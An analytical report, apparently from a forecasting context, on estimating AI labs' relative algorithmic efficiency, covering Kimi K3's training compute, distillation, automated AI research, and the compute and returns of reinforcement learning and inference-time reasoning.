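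The second change concerns how information moves between layers. Normally, each layer receives a running total of everything computed before it, which dilutes the early results. K3's layers can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain at 1.25×. If gains multiplied, everything else would have to supply the remaining 2×.

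The third change makes it practical to have so many experts. K3 compresses each token's representation to half its width before sending it to the selected experts, which reduces the data that chips must exchange. Moonshot also recalculates each expert's priority at every step so that all of them receive about the same number of tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that without this balancing, a few experts would attract most of the tokens while others stopped learning.

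According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot found that K3 needs about 2.5 times fewer FLOP than K2 to reach the same loss on text held out from training. The 2.5× figure therefore leaves out what K3 gained from reinforcement learning and captures only part of the benefit of data chosen to improve particular skills. It also counts FLOP rather than chip-hours, so it would be no lower if K3's design were harder to run efficiently.

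Most importantly for estimating $r$, the 2.5× figure compares Moonshot with itself a year earlier. Ho and colleagues (2024), who also measured loss, found that the whole field improved about 3× a year. On that basis, Moonshot's pre-training methods improved at roughly the usual rate, and the 2.5× belongs in $g^t$. An analyst who multiplied K3's efficiency by 2.5 after adjusting for the date would count the same progress twice.

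### Estimating K3's training compute

K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so its pre-training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For K3, the active parameters are known, and an analyst can bracket the number of tokens:

| Assumed training tokens | Reason | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as K2 | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 30 trillion | In between | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
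| 50 trillion | Tokens grow in proportion to active parameters | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

The central estimate is about half the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B two years earlier. Using K3's total parameters would make the estimate 27 times too high. It excludes reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used heavily.

This estimate lets us compare K3 with R1, another Chinese reasoning model. K3 scores 17 ECI points higher, which corresponds to about 70 times the effective compute. It used nearly 5 times as much training compute, so the remaining factor of about 15 is attributed to better methods. The models were released 18 months apart, so methods improved by 6× a year. The low and high token counts give 9× and 4× a year.

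Relative to the field, Moonshot's efficiency in mid-2026 was the same as DeepSeek's in early 2025 if the field improved at 6× a year, and about half of DeepSeek's if it improved at 10× a year. The uncertainty in K3's score alone could change either result by nearly a factor of two, so the comparison is not good evidence that either lab was better than the other.

Even when a closed model's training compute is unknown, we can estimate how much compute would make its developer and another lab equally efficient. Claude Fable 5 scores 5 points higher than K3, which corresponds to about 3.5 times the effective compute. Anthropic and Moonshot were equally efficient if Fable 5 took about $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. If it took more, Moonshot was more efficient.

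OpenAI probably used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5 in 2024, so Fable 5 may well be above the break-even point. If Fable 5 used $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Moonshot would be three times as efficient. But a leading lab's newest model does not always use the most compute (GPT-5, for example, did not), and we don't know how much reinforcement learning went into K3 or Fable 5.

Artificial Analysis, which is independent of Moonshot, scored K3 at 57.1, fourth of 580 models, against 59.9 for Fable 5. An analyst can be fairly confident about K3's capability and can roughly estimate its pre-training compute, but still needs to know how much compute the American models used.

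### Choosing a value for a rival

An analyst with no direct evidence about a well-resourced lab should start with $r = 1$. An 80% range of a quarter to four, or 5 or 6 ECI points in either direction, seems reasonable. The MIT regression shows differences between labs and between models from one lab that, at face value, would justify a wider range of about a tenth to ten. Wrong compute figures and small distilled models inflate those differences, so the range for a lab's main model is probably narrower.

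If $g$ comes from trend lines, which follow the record holders, one half would be a sensible central value for a lab not known to set records.

If the rival has disclosed the parameters and tokens of a recent model, the direct comparison is much better than any developer effect, but one efficient model is only partial evidence about the next. In the regression, labs' average efficiencies typically differ by a factor of about 3, and models within a lab by a factor of about 4. Given those spreads, if a lab releases a model ten times as efficient as its peers', the best guess is that its next model will be only about twice as efficient as theirs. A second efficient model from the same lab would justify a higher estimate, particularly if the lab had trained it from scratch.

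## How efficiency advantages arise, spread and stay secret

A lab that was three times as efficient as its peers a year ago may have since lost that advantage, because labs copy good methods and train on each other's outputs. An analyst reusing an old value of $r$ therefore needs some idea of where the advantage came from and who else could get it.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, 2026) examines whether labs with little compute can make up for it with efficiency. Ho has in mind a compute gap of about tenfold; Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A lab with less compute can invent better methods, copy other labs' methods, or train on the outputs of stronger models. Ho judges each route by whether it helps the lab with less compute more than the lab with more. A method that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged,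 so its benefit belongs in the field-wide factor $g^t$, while $r$ includes only advantages that one lab has and most others lack.

### Inventing better methods

A lab that is short of compute has a reason to find ways to use less. Osmonbekov quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who says Chinese labs found ways to make the attention calculation about ten times simpler. Burke says export controls pushed them to find a more efficient technique, while American labs at first used more compute. Ho adds that a small lab is better placed to try a risky design. If the design fails, a leading lab loses a training run that costs many times more.

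A tenfold reduction in the compute used for attention probably reduces total training compute by much less, because attention's share of the total depends on the length of the text. When a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B trains on passages of about 8,000 tokens, attention's comparisons between tokens take less than a tenth of the FLOP, so doing them with a tenth of the compute would cut the total by less than 10%. The saving is much larger for passages of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it affects the price of running a model on long documents more than it affects the efficiency factor.

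Small labs are arguably at a disadvantage because finding good methods takes compute too. Labs have to test whether an idea still works in larger runs, and experiments already use most of their R&D compute. Leading labs can also pay more. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for purchasing power. And the biggest inventions of recent years, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had a lot of compute, though perhaps none of these inventions strictly needed it.

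That record covers only a few very large inventions, and DeepSeek has produced useful smaller ones. Still, a chip shortage seems more likely to change what a lab works on than to make it invent faster overall, so an analyst shouldn't raise a rival's $r$ for that reason alone.

### Copying other labs' methods

Labs can copy a breakthrough quickly, even when its inventor publishes few details. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and several labs had their own reasoning models within months. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the technique. These delays are counted from OpenAI's announcement, though, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier.

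Knowing that a result is possible, and roughly how it was achieved, can be enough for another team to reproduce most of it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of DeepMind's design had built RoseTTAFold. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute.

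A lab that copies the leaders' methods still lags behind them. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it would have to train a new model, which might take three months. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the leaders would gain 3 or 4 points in that time. The lab also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their research costs.

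Large labs also copy from small ones, which is why copying does badly on Ho's test. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed technical reports and let anyone download their models, so an American lab can adopt their designs and use them with far more compute. Researchers also move in both directions. The flow of ideas may even favour the large labs, since the leading American companies publish much less about their methods.

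An analyst mainly needs to know whether the lab has published the method behind its advantage. If it has, other labs will probably use the method in their next generation of models, so the analyst should move $r$ most of the way back towards 1 after a year. An advantage from an unpublished method could last longer, but an outsider will rarely know what the method is.

### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs helps a lagging lab much more than the leader, so this route passes the test. Ho tentatively guesses that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

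The compute saved by distillation depends heavily on what one measures. DeepSeek used R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. An ordinary model would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match their scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Ho thinks broader comparisons are more informative. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a factor of six. A threefold saving would bring a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute from about 9 ECI points behind to about 5.

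Very small models can't absorb everything a strong one knows. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA, while the Qwen models distilled from it score 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially when recalling facts. A leading lab can also keep its best model to itself. Ho expects labs to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own too, because a model learns some skills only from its own trial and error.

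American security agencies give distillation a larger role. In September 2026 they published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call this the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Osmonbekov reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own science.

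The advisory is weak evidence of how much of the early DeepSeek models' efficiency came from the outputs of American models. It lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek used for V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than half a year after both, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

Distillation also distorts an efficiency estimate, as it did for Nvidia's Minitron, because the student's training compute leaves out the teacher's. Nearly all the missing compute was used to train the teacher, so adding the compute used to generate its answers would barely change the estimate. For example, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to generate them, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

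An analyst can allow for this by splitting the lab's relative efficiency in two:

$$r = r_{\text{own}} \times r_{\text{teacher}}$$

Suppose a rival trains a model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and a typical lab would have needed $6 \times 10^{25}$ to match it, so $r = 3$. If training on a teacher model's outputs accounts for a factor of 2, the rival's own methods account for the remaining 1.5. The analyst should use 3 while the rival is catching up with models it can query, but 1.5 if it tries to build something stronger than any of them. Using 1.5 lowers the capability estimate by about 3 ECI points. The split is guesswork for most labs, but an analyst who leaves it out is assuming that the rival will always have a teacher.

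### AI systems that do AI research

Labs used to use extra compute mainly for more experiments and larger training runs. Now they also use it to run AI agents, which do a growing part of the research. In April 2026, Ho called this a wildcard that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This might make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because research doesn't divide neatly among many workers.

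That figure is less dramatic than it looks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

A lab with 3.5 times the compute and equal labour progresses 1.8 times as fast, just from running more experiments. That is nearly Parrack's figure before counting any automated researchers. If the lab also had 3.5 times the labour, and the extra labour were fully useful, it would progress 3.5 times as fast.

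If the leader's research makes its training six times as efficient each year, a rival whose research runs at the slower pace in Parrack's estimate would make its own training 2.6 times as efficient. The leader's efficiency advantage would then grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, or 3 to 4 ECI points. With the full 3.5-fold difference in research speed, it would grow by about 5 points a year. Both figures are for a rival that copies nothing from the leader.

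OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). However, in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI expected its overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

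METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

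Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the pace of capability progress if training compute kept growing at its old rate. The multiple is more than two because methods would have to supply all the extra progress.

The equation for effective compute gives a similar answer. Suppose effective compute used to grow about 25-fold a year, with 6-fold coming from methods and a little over 4-fold from hardware and longer runs. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing about 625-fold a year. If training compute kept growing as before, methods would have to become about 150 times as efficient each year. The table repeats the calculation for METR's estimates, using the slope from the Llama models.

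| Pace compared with before | Where the estimate comes from | Implied yearly gain from methods | Lead gained each year over a lab at the old pace (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 8× | 1 |
| 1.4× | Models from all developers included | 22× | 5 |
| 1.9× | Main estimate | 110× | 12 |
| 2.8× | Top of the 95% interval | 2,000× | 23 |

The last two rows are hard to believe as pure gains in training efficiency, since earlier progress at the frontier fits 3× to 6× a year. A slope from older Llama models may understate how much added compute now improves capability, particularly in reinforcement learning. The index may also overstate the acceleration, and METR has no settled explanation for why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. However, *AI Is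 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic's methods or data have probably improved faster than before, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli argues that this leaves out the growth in Anthropic's R&D compute, since a lab with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that growth brings AI's share below half. The dispute matters for regulation, but less for comparing labs. A lab needs chips both to run automated researchers and to test their ideas, so the lab with more compute gains more on either account.

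A rival gets some of the benefit, because it can use a leading lab's released models in its own research. The American agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write internal software, for example. But a rival can't use models the leader hasn't released, and it has fewer chips for experiments. Automated research therefore seems likely to widen efficiency gaps over the next year or two, though copying and distillation have so far kept the overall difference in capability fairly steady. When projecting a year ahead, an analyst might reasonably put a lab with a small fraction of the leader's compute 2 or 3 ECI points further behind than equal rates of progress would imply. The table is a poor basis for a larger adjustment, because METR studied only one company.

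### What outsiders can't check

METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), replying for Anthropic, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

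*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw unpublished measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and of the compute Anthropic spent on each. An analyst could use those numbers to separate $E$ from $F$ for a leading lab. The published result shows roughly how fast Anthropic's capability is rising, but not whether its advantage comes from a trick that a rival could copy in two weeks or from thousands of experiments that a rival lacks the resources to run.

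A lab's public statements are an imperfect substitute for its private estimates. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader would probably have assumed a figure further below two.

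Outsiders also see the strongest models late, so an analyst who compares a rival with the best released model may underestimate how far ahead the leader is. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Claude Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on internal models.

The Mythos jump shows how little an outsider can learn about a closed lab's methods. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the jump at more than six months of extra progress. At 14 ECI points a year, six months is worth about 7 points, or nearly six times the effective compute. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers rather than AI assistance, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". Outside analysts could measure the jump after the release, but they could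 not have predicted it from Anthropic's chips or told how much of it came from a larger run and how much from a new method.

Secrecy slows copying, so a closed lab's advantage should last longer than one based on published designs. How much longer depends on security. Parrack warns that an American lead could disappear overnight if a rival stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, and that leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A successful theft would raise a rival's $r$ without showing up in its chip count, technical reports or earlier models.

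Labs could disclose some useful numbers without revealing their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, including how a lab allocates its compute. A breakdown that covered individual training runs would narrow estimates of the share $s$, the largest uncertainty in converting a chip count into training compute, but it would leave the efficiency factor as uncertain as before.

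## Counting reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens counts only pre-training compute. It leaves out reinforcement learning (RL) and the compute used each time someone runs the model. Until late 2024, an analyst could ignore RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models before then used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Labs have since increased RL compute far faster than pre-training compute, and the same model can now score very differently depending on how long its user lets it run.

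### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats the same short cycle hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The lab draws a batch of tasks, and the model generates several attempts at each.
2. A program scores every attempt, for example by checking the final answer or running tests on the code.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the average for the same task. It then adjusts the parameters so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.

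Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Each step therefore took 8,192 attempts and up to 134 million tokens. Some of that work is always wasted. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, but generation usually takes up most of the chips' time. This is because the model produces the tokens of each attempt one after another, and the chip must read the parameters from memory again for each one. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it needs to read one byte. To run at full speed, it would have to work on roughly 300 attempts at once, and long attempts take up so much memory that far fewer may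 fit. In the update step, the attempts are already written, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

Suppose generation reaches 5% utilisation and updates reach 35%. Per parameter and token, generation then takes $2/0.05 = 40$ units of chip time and the update takes $6/0.35 \approx 17$. Generation accounts for 70% of the time, and utilisation across the whole RL run is only 14%. If the lab discards half the attempts before the update, generation's share rises to 82%. The 5% is an assumption, and a lab with short attempts and good software could do considerably better.

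### Which chips can do the work

Pre-training needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Generation for reinforcement learning requires much less data exchange, because each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, works on its own attempts, and sends back only text and scores.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, split their chips into generators and trainers. The generators wrote attempts continuously, and the trainers sent them new parameters after each update. This setup reached a given score with less compute than alternating between batches of generation and training, mainly because fewer chips sat idle. The best setting let the trainers get up to eight steps ahead of the generators, so the generators don't need the newest parameters immediately. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up one terabyte,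 which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in about 80 seconds. A lab could therefore put its generators in a different city from its trainers.

A rival can also use chips that are poor for pre-training to do generation. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export rules. It has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit peak speed but reads memory about 20% faster. By peak speed, 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100-equivalents, but for generation they could do roughly the work of 100,000 H100s. An analyst whose rival holds many such chips should make two separate counts, one by peak speed for pre-training and one by memory speed for RL and for running models.

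### How much RL adds to the training total

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 trained without worked examples, took about 100,000 H800 chip-hours of RL. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. That figure compares chip-hours. Given the utilisation figures above, the share in FLOP would be about 1.5%.

The share then rose quickly. RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of a lab's total training compute, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, at around 4× a year.

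The usual formula misses more compute the closer a lab has come to that limit. If a lab gives RL as much chip time as pre-training, RL adds about 40% to the FLOP total. RL can add more for a small model. At 14% utilisation, the 10,500 chips that Reflection had for RL on its Beam model would take about ten days to perform as many FLOP as Beam's whole pre-training run.

The central estimate of $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for Kimi K3 covers only pre-training. If RL used as much compute as pre-training, the total would double. K3's advantage over R1 would then imply that methods improved by a little under 4× a year instead of 6×. An analyst who omits RL from a rival's compute attributes RL's effect to better methods, which makes the rival look more efficient than it is.

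A chip-based estimate has the opposite problem. The worked example of one million H100-equivalents assumed 90 days at 35% utilisation. If the lab spends half of those days on RL at 14%, the total falls from $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The model isn't necessarily weaker, because a FLOP of RL can add more capability than a FLOP of pre-training.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

At first, RL improved models far more per FLOP than pre-training did. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 had $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, so tripling pre-training would have cost another $400 million and tripling post-training only another $4 million. The new post-training methods also let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training,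 so it could match the $202 million model for about $22 million.

That explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same RL to GPT-4.5 itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had neither the time nor the data. With a larger model, every attempt takes more compute, as does every experiment needed to make the training work. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster". This account is an outsider's reconstruction, though it fits the order of events.

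In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that once RL made up a large part of the compute budget, scaling it further would take much more compute, so OpenAI would have to increase the whole budget again.

The forecast was correct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that OpenAI used that many chips for pre-training for the first time. So OpenAI went back to larger pre-training runs as well as more RL.

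Judging by the number of chips, pre-training took roughly $7 \times 10^{26}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, if they were GB200s running at 35% utilisation for the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5. Transformer reported that the old trend between GPT generations would have put GPT-5 at $10^{27}$ FLOP. On these assumptions, OpenAI reached that level about a year late.

The bigger training run helped more on some tests than on others. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 61.2 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9, both behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3%. An analyst who knew only that OpenAI had trained its largest model would have expected Astra to lead Sol by more on the index.

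### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training compute would produce the same gain as reasoning training. Epoch fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably used as the base for o1. The ratio was about 9× on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Across GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original models.

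DeepSeek's models give a similar figure on a broader measure. R1's 7-point ECI lead over V3 corresponds to about six times the effective compute.

The 10× figure is hard to use for several reasons. Nobody outside the labs knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For example, the researchers treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training because Anthropic had called it an upgraded version. The curve has few data points, and its high end describes models too large for anyone to have trained on the available text. The gain also depends on the subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and two others, a test of creative writing and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, showed very little. Mathematics and programming gained most, probably because a program can check the answers.

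An analyst should count reasoning training only once in an estimate. A rival that adopted it in 2025 has an efficiency gain of perhaps 10× over a reference model from before o1, but it gets no advantage from this over a reference model that already reasons. Yearly rates from 2023–2025 trend lines already include reasoning training, so an analyst who applies 10× a year and then another 10× for reasoning counts it twice.

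Those rates may be unusually high for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Reasoning models apparently caused the acceleration. If part of it came from raising RL from about 1% of training compute to a large share, labs can't repeat that part.

### How the returns to RL scale

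Unlike pre-training, RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks seems to level off. Khatri and colleagues describe the success rate $R$ after RL compute $F$ as

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (F_{\text{mid}}/F)^{B}}$$

where $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $F_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, roughly the value for their best recipe in one comparison, doubling the compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain. Doubling it again brings 94%.

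The researchers used more than 400,000 GB200 chip-hours to test this. In the longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. The ceiling differed between recipes. One recipe levelled off at a success rate of 52%, and calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised that to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a lab with few chips for experiments could easily choose the wrong one.

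A stronger base model also raised the maximum performance that RL could reach. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. A rival therefore can't make up for weak pre-training indefinitely by adding more RL.

Cheng and colleagues tested how well such predictions hold beyond the data used to make them. They fitted the S-shaped curve, and a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics kept improving along the simpler curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding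 and planning. Meta has reported steady gains that follow the simpler curve for its Muse Spark model, but these were measured on training scores, which may overstate the improvement.

All of this evidence comes from small runs. A GB200 running at full speed for 100,000 hours would supply about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 0.3% of the worked estimate for the rival. Labs also keep adding tasks and improving the base model, which changes the ceiling. An analyst can expect diminishing returns within one RL run but has no good basis for saying where a leading lab's returns will run out.

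### Tasks as a separate constraint

RL also needs tasks that a program can score, and the number of these tasks doesn't depend on how many chips a rival has. Mathematics problems are easy to prepare because each needs only a correct answer to compare against. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 of them and went through the set repeatedly. Training a model to do office work or maintain software requires environments, which are simulated computers with files, tools and automatic tests. Someone has to build each environment and check it for ways the model could cheat.

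Startups now sell such environments. Epoch AI interviewed people from these startups and from AI labs for a January 2026 guide to the subject. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI named the speed of building environments as one limit on how fast RL can grow.

A rough calculation suggests that a task can cost more to build than to train on. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 32 attempts at a task, each 100,000 tokens long. At 5% utilisation, an H100 generates about 250 tokens per second for this model, so the attempts take 3.6 chip-hours. Including the training updates, that costs about $10 at $2 per chip-hour. A task that takes an engineer a day to build costs far more, unless the lab can spread the cost over many models. A rival that suddenly acquires more chips may therefore need some time before it can put them all to good use in RL.

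### Spending more compute on each answer

Someone running a finished model can also get a better result by using more compute. An answer with ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times as much compute. There are three main ways to use the extra tokens. The model can reason for longer, it can make several attempts in parallel, or a team of copies can divide the task.

Longer reasoning makes a large difference at first. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* scores the same model at five effort settings on its index:

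| Effort setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 43 |
| Medium | 52 |
| High | 55 |
| Extra high | 55 |
| Maximum | 57 |

(OpenAI's figure of 61.2 may come from a different version of the index.) The lowest and highest settings differ by 14 points, about five times the gap that Artificial Analysis found between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the gain came from the first step up, and going from high to extra high added nothing.

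Parallel attempts help when someone can recognise a success. OpenAI tested two models on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts | Expected within four if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |

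The last column is calculated as if each attempt had the same chance of success on every task. Sol fell far short of those figures because its failures were concentrated on tasks it could rarely or never solve, where repeated attempts help little. Four attempts by Sol solved fewer tasks than one by Astra.

RL changes how much a model gains from repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL, giving them either one attempt or 1,024. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that RL raised the success rate on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per problem, down from 3.24. In such cases, RL mostly taught the model to need fewer attempts on problems it could already solve by trying many times.

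RL did more than that on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded. It raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. So a rival that is behind in RL may be closer to the leaders than its single-attempt scores suggest, provided it has enough compute for many attempts and can tell which one is right.

Teams of agents are useful for tasks that divide into parts, such as software tests and literature searches. They help less with a proof in which each step depends on the last. If a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can finish the task at most five times as fast as one.

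### A rate of exchange between training and inference

Epoch AI's study of reasoning models comes closest to giving a rate at which inference-time compute substitutes for training compute. Anthropic let users run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, so the researchers could separate the two effects. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain of roughly 10×, or about 3.2× each. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If $m$ is the number of times more tokens a model uses than the reference, this suggests

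$$\text{effective compute} \approx E \times F \times m^{\rho}, \quad \rho \approx 0.4 \text{ to } 0.5$$

Using ten times as many tokens would then raise capability about as much as using 2.5 to 3.2 times the training compute, or by 4 to 5 ECI points. The estimate is based on one pair of models from early 2025 and on benchmarks that suit reasoning. Astra's scores suggest that the exponent falls towards zero at high effort.

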